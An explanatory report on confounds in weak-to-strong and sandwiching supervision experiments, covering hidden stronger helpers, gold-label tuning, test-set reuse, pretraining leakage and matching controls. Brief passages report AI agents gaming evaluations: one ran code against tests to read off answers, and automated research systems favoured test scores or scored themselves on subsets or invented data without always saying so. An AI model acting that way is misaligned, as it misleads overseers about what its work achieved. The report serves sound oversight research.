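# Hidden stronger helpers as confounds in weak-to-strong supervision experiments

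## What weak-to-strong experiments measure, and what counts as outside help

Weak-to-strong experiments test whether a less capable supervisor can get good work out of a more capable AI model. The supervisor is either a small language model or a person without the relevant training. The supervisor's judgments are supposed to be the only guidance the stronger model gets. The researchers have the correct answers and use them afterwards to score the stronger model. These experiments are part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of what a task requires.

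The results are misleading when something besides the weak supervisor also guided the stronger model. For example, a third model might clean up the supervisor's labels, or the researchers might try twenty prompts and keep the one that agreed best with the correct answers. The final score would then overstate what the weak supervisor contributed. A helper is any model, tool, person or source of labels that adds information beyond the weak supervisor's own. A helper is hidden if the stated comparison leaves it out and it would be missing in the situation the experiment imitates, where nobody knows the right answers.

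### Why researchers stage these experiments

Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more frequent. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives almost the same example and adds that models already generate vast amounts of code.

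Researchers can't yet test how well people could supervise a model that outperforms everyone, because they would need both such a model and someone able to grade its work. Instead, they choose a supervisor much weaker than a present-day model and keep the correct answers out of its reach. Much depends on these experiments because there is little evidence from practice to compare them with. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

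### Training on weak labels, and sandwiching

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a small pretrained language model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers to a task, called gold labels. The weak supervisor then labeled examples it had not seen, making some mistakes. The researchers fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on these weak labels alone. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on the gold labels to find out what it could do with perfect supervision. The tasks were language classification on 22 datasets, chess puzzles, and predicting which of several chatbot replies a person would prefer.

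A student that only copied its supervisor would copy the errors too and do no better, but students in these experiments usually beat their supervisors. The hope is that a large pretrained model already represents the task well, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task is meant. On this view, the supervisor draws out an ability it could not have taught. The experiment is meant to elicit the strong student's own knowledge, so knowledge from anywhere else counts as outside help and contaminates the measurement.

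In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a design with human participants, called sandwiching. The model is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than another. The goal is to find a procedure that lets the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers first train a model to write short functions, and then people who cannot code try to reach the same performance with a process of their own. In another, experts in economics or physics train a model to answer long questions, and people who know very little about the field try to match them. In a third example, about translation, the less capable group speaks only one of the two languages and might have a dictionary for the other.

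In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a protocol and tested a simplified version with people questioning a chat assistant. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some skill or knowledge it needs. In the full protocol, they work on the model in rounds until they are convinced that it performs satisfactorily. During these rounds they may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts grade the result at the end. Where a test with known answers exists, gold labels can replace the experts' grading. Bowman and colleagues consider this a relaxation of the design, because without experts it is hard to measure the best that expert supervision would have achieved. Researchers still use these roles. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable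 Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who can neither fully specify a piece of software nor reliably check it, and expert evaluation measures how close the result came to what the user meant.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues score a student by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (gold-trained score − weak score)

The gold-trained score, often called the ceiling, is the accuracy of the copy of the strong model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 90%, the gap is 30 points. A student at 75% has covered 15 of them, so its PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. PGR is 0 when the student matches its supervisor and 1 when it reaches the ceiling, but it can fall outside that range. If a well-informed helper lifts the student to 93%, for example, the PGR is 33/30, or 1.1.

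A helper that adds points to the student's score without changing the other two scores raises PGR by those points divided by the gap, so the same unearned accuracy raises PGR more when the gap is small. In the example above, three unearned points add 3/30 = 0.1. If the supervisor scored 80% under the same ceiling, the gap would be 10 points and three unearned points would add 3/10 = 0.3. Half of a reported PGR of 0.6 could then come from a prompt that somebody picked using the gold labels. A poorly trained ceiling also raises PGR, because it shrinks the gap. If the ceiling in the first example came out at 85% instead of 90% because the researchers trained it less carefully, the student at 75% would move from 0.5 to 0.6 without having improved.

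Dividing by the gap between the floor and the ceiling also magnifies ordinary noise. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), one student had an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. The ceiling was 0.898, which implies a gap of about 21 points, so the division made the error nearly five times as large. An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes PGR values as noisy and heavy-tailed, and notes that they can become arbitrarily large when the floor and the ceiling are close together. The paper therefore averages the raw scores before taking the ratio. Averaging reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the effect of help that shifts every score in the same direction.

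A wide gap between the weak and strong models is better protection. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues give a wide gap as one reason for pairing a 0.5-billion-parameter weak model with a 4-billion-parameter strong model.

### The test for legitimate help

Weak-to-strong experiments imitate a future in which a model outperforms every available person, so there is no answer key. The test for any help is therefore whether it would exist if nobody knew the right answers. A technique that relies on an answer key may work very well today, but the key would not be available in that future.

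This rule came up earlier in discussion of Cotra's sandwiching proposal. A commenter asked that "the experts be completely and totally absent from the training process", along with all their data. Cotra agreed and regretted not stressing this more in the post. In the post's appendix, Cotra expects techniques that succeed in sandwiching to keep working once models surpass the best humans, but only if researchers were careful to keep the experts' expertise out of any systems that helped the non-experts.

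The strong model under supervision does not count as outside help, because by definition it exists in the future the experiment imagines. The supervisor may therefore question it, compare its answers for consistency, or train it to explain itself in simpler terms. Bowman and colleagues give their participants this freedom on the understanding that the model is capable but untrustworthy, and that they have no straightforward way to be certain when it is right.

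A second model that is stronger than the supervisor and trusted to be right is acceptable only if the researchers disclose and justify its use. Someone has to establish that trust, and in the future that these experiments simulate, the second model would need supervision as much as the student. An experiment that relies on such a helper measures what a weak supervisor can do with reliable, stronger help. That may be worth knowing, but the calculation of performance gap recovered (PGR) should then account for the helper. Suppose a helper that scores 72% by itself filters the labels of a 60% supervisor, and the student scores 75% against a ceiling of 90%. The PGR is 0.5 measured from the supervisor, but 3/18, or about 0.17, measured from the helper.

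Burns and colleagues also tried a chain in which the weak supervisor's labels train a somewhat larger model, that model labels data for a still larger one, and so on up to the strong student. The intermediate models are more capable than the supervisor, but they don't count as outside help because they learned the task only from its labels, directly or through earlier models in the chain.

Gold labels count as outside help if researchers use them to tune anything, such as a prompt, a learning rate or when to stop training, but not if they only use them to score the finished result, because scoring doesn't change that result. Burns and colleagues also allow gold labels for scientific and evaluation purposes, although these labels would be missing for tasks beyond human evaluation. In practice, scoring can easily turn into tuning. Burns and colleagues say they evaluated against gold labels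 many times while developing their methods, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks throughout.

Whether written knowledge counts as outside help is harder to decide. Cotra counts models that fetch and summarize relevant papers among the aids a non-expert might have, while Bowman and colleagues forbid even existing material by the experts. The test suggests a rule between these two positions. General background is allowed because people in the imagined future will still have dictionaries, textbooks and old papers, but a paper that contains the answer to the question at hand is not, because nobody would have been able to write it. Researchers can, however, enforce the stricter rule without reading every paper first.

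### How help gets in

Six routes account for the cases that matter here.

- An auxiliary model, from outside the named pair, labels, filters or writes part of the training material. Burns and colleagues note that some of the chatbot replies in their preference data may have come from stronger models.
- Researchers tune prompts and settings on gold labels. Burns and colleagues measured one instance on their language tasks: choosing when to stop training by gold accuracy, instead of by agreement with the weak labels, added about 10 percentage points of PGR, and they rule it out as a valid method.
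- Researchers reuse the test set, changing the method after each look at the score. Wen and colleagues took all labels away from the AI agents in their study but let them submit predictions for scoring without limit.
- A privileged tool or piece of information gives the answer away. One of the agents in Anthropic's study had to predict whether code was correct, and found that it could run the code against some tests and read off the result (the researchers disqualified the entry).
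- Researchers use the answers to construct the task. Wen and colleagues balanced true and false labels at every difficulty level of their coding questions, which closes one shortcut but also makes it a safe assumption that half the answers are true.
- The strong model has already met the answers, or close variants of them, in its training text. This is pretraining leakage.

Reusing a test set reveals information about its labels through the scores, even if the researchers never hand over a label. Anyone who changes a single prediction, resubmits and sees the exact score change learns the answer to that item. Picking the best of many attempts extracts the same kind of information more slowly. On a related problem, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) takes the strict view that evaluating a model in a new domain counts as using that domain, so the evaluator can no longer claim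 generalization to it. It acknowledges that researchers still do this because they need some way to monitor progress.

Pretraining leakage is the most awkward of the six because it comes from inside the strong model, the one resource the test allows the supervisor to use outright. That model has learned partly from text written by people who knew the answers. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models' pretraining data included simple science questions similar to those in one of their datasets. No such text would exist for abilities beyond the human level, which may make them harder to elicit.

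Some models have memorized far more test material than others. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four public base models (pretrained and not yet fine-tuned) keep writing after they had answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other questions from the same tests, with their answers. It did so for 85% of OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, and 80% of GSM8K, which covers school mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for none of OpenBookQA and under 1% of GSM8K. A weak supervisor that trained the ERNIE model on OpenBookQA would probably be prompting it to recall text it had already memorized. PGR alone would not reveal this, because the gold-trained copy has memorized the same text.

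### A supervisor that learned from gold labels

In the usual design, the weak supervisor is trained on correct answers. Burns and colleagues fine-tune most of their supervisors on gold labels, and Wen and colleagues set aside part of each dataset to train the weak model. Read literally, the test rules this out, because people facing a task that nobody can do would have no correct answers to train even a poor supervisor on.

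There is a fair defence of training the weak supervisor on gold labels. The labels are a way to create a supervisor of limited competence, and human supervisors acquired their competence somewhere too. PGR also accounts for this training, because the weak score already includes whatever the supervisor learned from the gold labels, and the student gets credit only for performance above that score.

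The defence is weaker on the kind of errors supervisors make. A small model that learned from correct answers has at least been trained on the right concept. A person judging work far beyond their understanding may have the wrong concept altogether and make systematic mistakes, which a student could learn very easily. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that weak models may err differently from people, and suggest that later work could use labels from third graders.

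Neither study settles whether training the supervisor on gold labels counts as outside help. It is reasonable to infer from the design that this is acceptable, provided the gold labels have no further role in training. The supervisor must label examples it did not train on, and nobody may retrain it after seeing the student's score.

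## Threats to validity and the controls that answer them

Outside help was a problem in experiments long before language models. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, describe the case of WIC, a US federal program intended to improve pregnancies among low-income women. Suppose a study finds that eligible women do better than ineligible women. The food stamp program has similar eligibility rules, so many women in the WIC group probably receive food stamps too, and the better nutrition could also improve their pregnancies. Some of the apparent benefit of WIC may therefore come from food stamps.

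Shadish and colleagues ask three questions about any suspected confound: how it would have operated in the particular study, whether there is evidence that it is plausible and not merely possible, and whether it would have pushed the result in the same direction as the reported effect. An influence that would not have pushed the result in that direction can't explain it, even if the influence was real. In weak-to-strong experiments the direction is usually clear, because extra information about the right answers tends to raise the student's score. But if researchers use gold labels to tune the ceiling, the gap widens and PGR falls, and a helper that improves a rival baseline makes the method under study look worse.

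### Four kinds of validity

In 1957 the psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished internal validity (whether the treatment made a difference in this instance) from external validity (to which other populations and settings the effect extends). Campbell and Stanley kept the distinction in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963) and listed eight threats to internal validity and four to external validity. Cook and Campbell expanded the scheme to four kinds of validity in 1979. Shadish and colleagues kept all four and broadened two of them.

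Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the outcome in the experiment at hand. Suppose a school offers extra teaching to children whose parents sign them up, and these children then do better than the rest. Those parents may also read to their children more and own more books, so the children might have done better anyway. The equivalent in a weak-to-strong experiment would be a strong student that could have reached the same score from a plain prompt, without a supervisor.

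Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether, and how strongly, treatment and outcome vary together. Researchers who run many tests and report only the ones that came out well will find relationships that don't exist, a practice that Shadish and colleagues call fishing. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% across three tests, 64% across twenty and 92% across fifty. Missing a real relationship is also common. According to a review that Shadish and colleagues cite, most psychotherapy studies that compared two treatments had very little chance of detecting a difference between them.

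Construct validity is about whether the names researchers use, such as "unemployed" for their participants or "psychotherapy" for their treatment, fit what they studied. One example in the book is about immigrants to the United States whom testers classed as intellectually disabled because they scored low on intelligence tests. The scores were real, but what they measured was better described as unfamiliarity with the country's language and culture.

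External validity concerns whether the same cause would have the same effect on other people, in other settings, or with other versions of the treatment and the outcome. A US experiment gave adults with intellectual disabilities job training and ordinary paid jobs, and their earnings rose. But only 5% of the people invited volunteered, the researchers screened out two-thirds of the volunteers, and none of the 12 sites was in the South, so it is hard to know how far the gains would extend beyond this group.

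Shadish and colleagues wrote about schools, clinics and welfare programs, so applying their terms to AI supervision is this report's inference from their definitions. On that reading, hidden help can damage all four kinds of validity, but most cases belong under construct validity. The student's score may be genuine and repeatable, but the treatment is mislabeled if it is called "weak supervision" when it also contained a stronger model or an answer key. Replication is a poor safeguard against this error because a second team that follows the same procedure will include the same helper. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem either, because it makes the groups comparable without changing what the treatment contains.

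### Threats that resemble hidden help

Treatment diffusion occurs when participants in one condition receive some of the treatment meant for the other. In a Florida welfare experiment, about a quarter of the control group crossed over and got job training meant only for the treatment group. People who cross over often keep quiet about it because they fear the researchers will stop them. In a weak-to-strong experiment, only the arm that sets the ceiling should receive gold labels. The labels diffuse into the student's arm when somebody uses them to pick the student's prompt or decide when to stop its training.

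In Florida, diffusion made the groups more alike and so hid part of the effect of the training. In a weak-to-strong experiment, anything that makes the two arms more alike instead looks like success, because success means scoring close to the gold-trained model.

Compensatory equalization occurs when the people who run a program think its design is unfair and make the groups' treatment more equal. One study compared usual day care with an enhanced program for homeless people with substance abuse problems. Staff complained about the inequality and gave some of the enhanced services to the usual-care clients. Well-meaning AI researchers can do something similar. If the student does badly, they may clean its training data, rewrite its prompt or try more settings for it than for the baselines. Shadish and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which lawyers in a district attorney's office thought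 a treatment was too favorable to defendants and refused to offer the plea bargains it required. An untuned baseline is at a similar disadvantage, though the cause is more likely to be neglect than an objection to the design.

Instrumentation is a change in the measuring device that looks like an effect of the treatment. Campbell and Stanley include changes in the observers or scorers, who may become more experienced between measurements. Many AI experiments use a script to extract the model's answer from its text, or a second model to grade it. Suppose a researcher reads the student's failures, finds correct answers that the script missed, and repairs the script. Unless the researcher also rescores the supervisor and the ceiling, part of the student's gain comes from the repair. The remedy is to use one fixed scorer for every arm, or to score everything with both versions if a change is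 unavoidable.

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal drew attention to the effects of experimenters' expectations. Teachers' beliefs about their pupils can become self-fulfilling, and a nurse who says that a pill will help can make an inert pill work better. Language models are sensitive to wording, and the person who writes the prompt often knows the answers. Someone who knows that the trickiest statements in a dataset are mostly false can easily, and unintentionally, write instructions that encourage suspicion. When the weak supervisor is a person, the original threat applies unchanged. Rosenthal and a colleague recommended masking, which means keeping the hypotheses from the people who administer a treatment. The equivalent here would be to keep the answers from the people who write prompts or talk to participants.

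The broadest of these threats is construct confounding, in which a treatment or group includes more than its name covers. Shadish and colleagues imagine a study of "unemployed" men who are also disproportionately African American and victims of racial prejudice. Results attributed to unemployment might then be partly due to prejudice. Similarly, in a weak-to-strong experiment, results attributed to weak supervision might be partly due to the strong model that filtered the labels.

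Several threats can operate at once, and Shadish and colleagues presume that a wrong conclusion is more likely when all of them bias the result in the same direction. This is a particular danger in machine learning because researchers tend to keep changes that raise a score and drop those that lower it.

### Leakage in machine learning

Machine learning researchers call much of this leakage, which *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes as anything in an evaluation that lets a model use information it should not have. Most of its authors worked at Kaggle, which hosts machine learning contests, and their cases come from there. In two of these contests, information leaked even though nobody handed over the labels. In a contest to find artificial "alien" signals in radio telescope data, the organizers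 processed the files class by class and left the timestamps on, so competitors could tell a file's class from its time. The code that made the artificial signals also used a lower numerical precision than the background recordings, and the tiny difference in the averages was enough to separate the two. In a contest on earthquake prediction, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data and used it to their advantage.

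Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, compiled leakage errors that affected nearly 300 papers across 17 scientific fields and sorted them into eight types under three headings. In the first, the training and test data are not cleanly separate. In the second, the model relies on a feature it shouldn't use, such as a patient's blood pressure medication to predict high blood pressure. In the third, the test data come from a different population than the one the scientific claim is about. The medication example is the closest to hidden help, because the feature is in the dataset but wouldn't help a doctor who doesn't yet know the diagnosis. But they had predictive models in mind, and a stronger model that filters a weaker one's labels doesn't fit neatly into any of their types.

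Some evidence suggests that one form of leakage, heavy reuse of test sets, does less harm than people feared. Sculley and colleagues say they were deeply surprised by the studies that found this. Image classifiers kept nearly the same ranking on newly collected pictures as on ImageNet, a standard test that thousands of papers had used. On Kaggle, rankings on the public leaderboard were a good guide to rankings on private data. But rankings can stay the same while every score is a few points too high, and PGR depends on the scores. If the supervisor, student and ceiling scores were all inflated equally, PGR would not change. The more likely problem is that researchers tune only the student, and the studies of rankings offer little reassurance about that.

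Sculley and colleagues still regard leakage as the most important pitfall in evaluating today's models. They suggest treating a test set as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it over a network to a model. By that standard, a test set can be used only once with a model that runs on another company's servers.

A dispute over domain generalization is closer to the problem of tuning on gold labels. Researchers in that field train a model on some kinds of data, such as photographs and paintings, and test it on another kind, such as sketches. Anyone who chooses a method's settings by accuracy on sketches has used the domain that the model was not supposed to have seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They compared three ways to choose: using held-out data from the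 training domains, leaving out one training domain at a time, and using data from the test domain, which they called an oracle. When every method followed the same rule, no specialized method beat well-tuned ordinary training by more than a point on average.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed the oracle but wanted researchers to label such results and limit their access to the test domain. In their own experiments, they evaluated on the test domain only once per setting, at the end of training. Sometimes researchers have no separate test labels. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the organizers of the main ImageNet challenge never released theirs, so papers report accuracy on the validation set, which makes the evaluation less trustworthy. Readers of a labeled oracle result know that the number is too high but not by how much, so someone still has to run the experiment without the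 oracle.

Automation makes selection faster and harder to see. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine learning research and write the papers. Each system has a component that decides which experiments to report. Luo and colleagues gave this component five candidate projects that ranked the same way on training, validation and test accuracy. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the project with the best validation score had the worst test score. A component that ignored the test scores would have picked the same project as before. Both systems systematically favored high test scores, even when training or validation results were weak.

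### How much a choice can be worth

If researchers try 64 settings and keep the one with the best gold score, their choice has 64 possible outcomes, so it passes at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information from the answer key to the method. The key to 500 true-or-false questions can hold 500 bits, so 6 bits are too few to reconstruct it.

Six bits can still make a large difference to a score. Suppose a method sorts statements into two groups, one mostly true and one mostly false, but can't tell which is which. If it guesses wrong, it scores 25%. A single bit from the answer key swaps the groups and raises the score to 75%. A bit count therefore limits how much information reached the method, but not how much that information improved its score.

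The 6-bit limit also depends on the researchers having listed the settings in advance and on their next steps being affected only by which setting wins. Someone who sees each exact score and adjusts the next attempt can learn much more. A score on 500 questions has 501 possible values, so each look can reveal up to about 9 bits, and twenty looks can reveal up to about 180. This calculation gives no useful limit if submissions are unlimited, as they were for the agents in Wen and colleagues' study.

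Selection inflates the score even when there is nothing to find. Take 20 settings that all have a true accuracy of 75%, and measure each on 500 test questions. The standard error of each score is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.0194, or 1.94 percentage points.

If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. That is 1.87 × 1.94 ≈ 3.6 points, so the winner will appear to score about 78.6% although it is no better than the others. On a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, 3.6 points are worth 0.18 of PGR. The result changes with the design:

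| Settings tried | Test questions | Correlation between scores | Expected inflation | PGR on a 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 0 | 3.6 points | 0.18 |
| 64 | 500 | 0 | 4.5 points | 0.23 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.75 | 1.8 points | 0.09 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 0 | 1.1 points | 0.06 |

Assuming independent errors is probably pessimistic. The settings usually share a model and always share the questions, so an unusually easy test set raises all their scores together and gives none of them an advantage. A correlation of 0.75 between their errors halves the inflation. Enlarging the test set reduces the inflation more than shortening the list of settings does.

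In this example all the settings were equally good, so the winner's lead would disappear on fresh questions. Real settings differ, and gold labels help researchers find the better ones. The gain from finding them carries over to fresh questions, but researchers without an answer key couldn't have obtained it. Testing on fresh questions therefore removes only the gain due to luck. To remove the rest, researchers have to choose the settings without gold labels.

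### Controls

The table pairs each threat with the control that most directly addresses it. These pairings are also inferences, though several of the controls are standard practice in machine learning.

| Threat | Form it takes in a weak-to-strong experiment | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing | Researchers report the best of many test scores | Sealed test set |
| Treatment diffusion | Gold labels decide the student's settings | Selection by weak labels only |
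| Compensatory equalization | The student gets help that the baselines lack | An arm with the helper removed |
| Construct confounding | A stronger model does work credited to the supervisor | Helper-alone baseline, and a substitute helper no stronger than the supervisor |
| Experimenter expectancies | People who know the answers shape the prompts | Masking, and a published count of gold labels and test queries |
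| Instrumentation | Scoring differs between arms | One fixed scorer |
| Pretraining leakage | The student recalls answers from its training text | New datasets |

A sealed test set contains items that researchers score only once, after they have fixed every choice. It has to be large because, at 75% accuracy, 500 questions leave a margin of error of almost 4 points either way, which is as big as the inflation it is meant to detect. With 5,000 questions, the margin is a little over 1 point. If the researchers revise the method after seeing the result, they need another sealed set.

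Researchers can select a setting using only weak labels by holding back some examples that the supervisor has labeled and keeping the setting whose student agrees with those labels most often. If the supervisor is right on 60% of true-or-false questions, a perfect student agrees with it on only 60% of them, while a student that copies every answer, including the mistakes, agrees on all of them. Selecting by agreement can therefore favor imitation and produce a worse student. The reported result should include that loss, because people supervising a model on tasks that nobody can check would face it too. An experiment in weakly supervised learning, discussed in the next section, measured the effect of removing the clean validation labels.

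A less demanding alternative is to tune the method with gold labels from other tasks, fix the settings, and only then turn to the task under study. This seems acceptable under the test for legitimate help, because people will still know the answers to easier questions when models surpass them on harder ones. It is convincing only if the tuning tasks are easier or different. Tuning on one half of a dataset and testing on the other half does not meet this condition, because the settings were chosen using gold labels from the task under study.

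The most direct way to find out what a helper contributed is to rerun the experiment without it. Shadish and colleagues generally prefer changing the design to adjusting the numbers afterwards. An adjustment requires full knowledge of how the unwanted influence works and a perfect measurement of it, and researchers rarely have either. The arm without the helper should get the same amount of tuning as the original, under the same rule. Otherwise it runs with settings that suited a different procedure.

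A helper-alone baseline is the score that the helper gets by answering the task itself. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and a student trained with both supervisor and helper scores 75%, for a PGR of 0.5. If the helper scores 74% alone, the student beats it by one point. Suppose also that the student scores 66% when the researchers remove the helper. PGR is then 6/30 = 0.2, so weak supervision did achieve something, but less than half of the headline figure. Both controls are needed because they measure different things. A poor helper-alone score doesn't prove that the helper was harmless, since a tool that only checks whether code runs would score terribly at writing code but could still improve a student a great deal.

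Removing the helper can also make the comparison unfair. If the helper filtered the supervisor's labels, the arm without it lacks both the filtering step and the helper's greater capability. Experimenters can separate these effects by substituting a helper that does the same job but is no more capable than the supervisor. If the gain persists with the substitute, it came from the procedure; if it disappears, it depended on the stronger helper's capability.

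Equal accuracy is not enough to make a fair substitute, because two models that each score 60% but make different mistakes provide more information together than either does alone. That extra information may be a legitimate resource, since there will always be plenty of fallible people to consult. The fair baseline for PGR is then the accuracy of the two models combined.

A published count would include how many gold labels the researchers had, what they used them for, and how many times they or their software scored anything on the test set. Readers could then do the selection arithmetic described earlier in this section. The count is more believable if the logs are published with it, because methodological flaws are hard to detect from a paper alone. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether automated research projects contained such flaws. It was right 51% of the time,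 about chance, when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. An auditor with 74% accuracy still misses a lot.

New datasets address the risk that the answers may have been in the student's training text. Luo and colleagues invented a task for this purpose, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of colored shapes. One rule, for instance, accepts a sequence only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. No such rules existed online for a model to memorize. The task suits their study but would be an odd choice for a weak-to-strong experiment, because the student has little existing knowledge of a brand-new rule for the supervisor to elicit. New questions that test a familiar skill, written after the student's training ended, are a better compromise, though researchers still need to check them for near-copies of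 older questions.

### The label-noise test

One further control detects a specific kind of cheating, direct use of the test labels. Before the experiment, someone flips a share q of the true-or-false test labels at random and keeps the list of flipped items secret. A method with true accuracy a can match a label in two ways. It can be right about an item whose label is intact, or wrong about an item whose label the experimenter flipped. If the method has had no access to the test labels, its expected score is

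a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q = q + a(1 − 2q).

If a fraction q of the labels is flipped, and q is below one half, a method's expected score against those labels is highest when its true accuracy a is 1, and it then equals 1 − q. With 20% of the labels flipped, even a method that is always correct has an expected score of only 80%. A score well above that suggests that the method had information about the flipped labels.

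Luo and colleagues ran this test on the two automated research systems with 20% and 30% noise, using their shape task and a test set of 10,000 sequences. They found no peeking by either system. One Agent Laboratory run scored 71% against a ceiling of 70%, and The AI Scientist v2 also exceeded the ceiling at times, but this was because the systems had evaluated themselves on a subset of the data, or on data they had made up. Some of the resulting papers didn't mention it. This is instrumentation in Campbell and Stanley's sense. A small subset is enough to explain an excess of one point, because the share of flipped labels among 200 randomly chosen items with 30% noise typically varies by about 3 points.

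The ceiling is a weak test for mediocre methods. With q = 0.2, a method that is right 75% of the time can expect to score 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 65%, so it could gain almost 15 points by peeking without going over 80%. Scoring the flipped items separately is more sensitive. A method that is right 75% of the time and doesn't peek should match only about 25% of the flipped labels. If it matches 35% of them while still getting 75% of the intact items right, it has almost certainly used the altered labels, provided there are enough flipped items. The standard error is about 1 point with 2,000 flipped items (20% of 10,000 labels), but more than 4 points with 100 (20% of 500).

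Neither version detects a knowledgeable helper. If a stronger model filters the training labels, the student's true accuracy a rises, but the score stays below the ceiling. It also stays there if the student memorized the published answers, because the student recalls the original labels and misses the flipped ones, or if researchers tune their prompts on a separate set of noise-free gold labels. A score below the ceiling therefore rules out only direct access to the altered labels.

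### Verdicts

A paper can contain several claims, and outside help may undermine one of them and leave another intact. Each verdict therefore applies to a claim, such as "the student outperforms its supervisor" or "this method beats that baseline". There are four:

- **Survives.** Without the help, the result keeps roughly its reported size, and any difference is within the variation between runs.
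- **Survives at reduced size.** The advantage is still there without the help, but it is clearly smaller than reported.
- **Fails.** Without the help, the advantage is gone, and the control was precise enough to have detected one worth having.
- **Untested.** Nobody has run the control that would decide the matter, or the control was too small to decide it.

If removing the helper lowers a student's PGR from 0.5 to 0.2, the claim that the student outperforms its supervisor would be rated "survives at reduced size", because the PGR is still above zero. The claim that the full procedure is much better than asking the helper directly would fail if the procedure led by only one point on a test set large enough to measure that difference.

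The precision condition keeps small controls from producing false failures. Shadish and colleagues warn that scientists often mistake a statistically insignificant effect for an absent one. Suppose a method beat its baseline by 3 points in the original experiment but tied it on a sealed test set, with a margin of error of 4 points. The original 3-point lead is within that margin, so the claim is untested.

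Some untested claims are more doubtful than others. Suppose researchers disclose that they picked the best of 20 settings on 500 questions. If the settings are equally good, luck adds at most about 3.6 points on average. Subtracting that would still leave most of a 15-point lead over the supervisor, though readers couldn't tell from the disclosure how much of the lead came from using gold labels to find a better setting. If a stronger model wrote the training labels and nobody measured its accuracy, there is no comparable figure to subtract, and the whole lead could come from that model.

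## Weakly supervised learning without its clean validation labels

Weakly supervised learning trains a classifier on labels that are cheap but often wrong, because correct labels would cost too much. These labels come from crowdworkers, databases of facts, or short rules that experts write. For example, one rule marks a movie review as positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented". When rules disagree, a majority vote settles the label. This field provides the clearest precedent for hidden gold labels, because one group of researchers removed those labels and measured the difference.

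On some datasets, several methods from 2020 and 2021 matched the accuracy of models trained on correct labels. They relied on a validation set, a batch of examples kept out of training, whose labels were clean (this field's word for gold). They appeared to need only weak labels because the training set contained no others.

Some methods used the clean labels for early stopping. A network trained on noisy labels tends to learn the broad pattern first and memorize the mistakes later, so its real accuracy rises and then falls. Measuring accuracy on clean validation examples shows when to stop. Other methods used the clean labels throughout training, for meta-learning. For example, L2R adjusts how much each weakly labeled example counts so that the model does as well as possible on the clean examples, and MLC learns to correct the weak labels with the same goal.

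### Three experiments on the same clean labels

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested five methods on eight English datasets. The methods were plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, L2R, MLC, and two others, BOND and COSINE, that partly retrain a model on its own predictions. All five started from RoBERTa-base, a language model pretrained on about 100 billion words. The datasets involved classifying news topics, movie and business reviews, question types, and relations between things mentioned in a text, as well as recognizing names. Their clean validation sets ranged from about 200 examples to 12,000.

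In the first experiment, Zhu and colleagues chose each method's settings with clean validation labels, with weak validation labels from the same rules that labeled the training data, or at random with no validation data (L2R and MLC cannot run without it). All five methods produced models more accurate than the weak labels when given clean validation labels. With weak validation labels, they barely outperformed the rules and did no better than with random settings. By the standard of the previous section, the claim that these methods improve on weak labels using weak labels alone fails on these datasets.

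The second experiment varied the number of clean validation labels from 5 to 50 per class, or from 50 to 500 sentences for the two name-recognition datasets. The methods usually needed only a few clean labels to beat the weak labels, and the gains mostly leveled off at about 30 per class or 200 sentences. This result favors the methods, because few projects lack the budget to label 30 examples per class.

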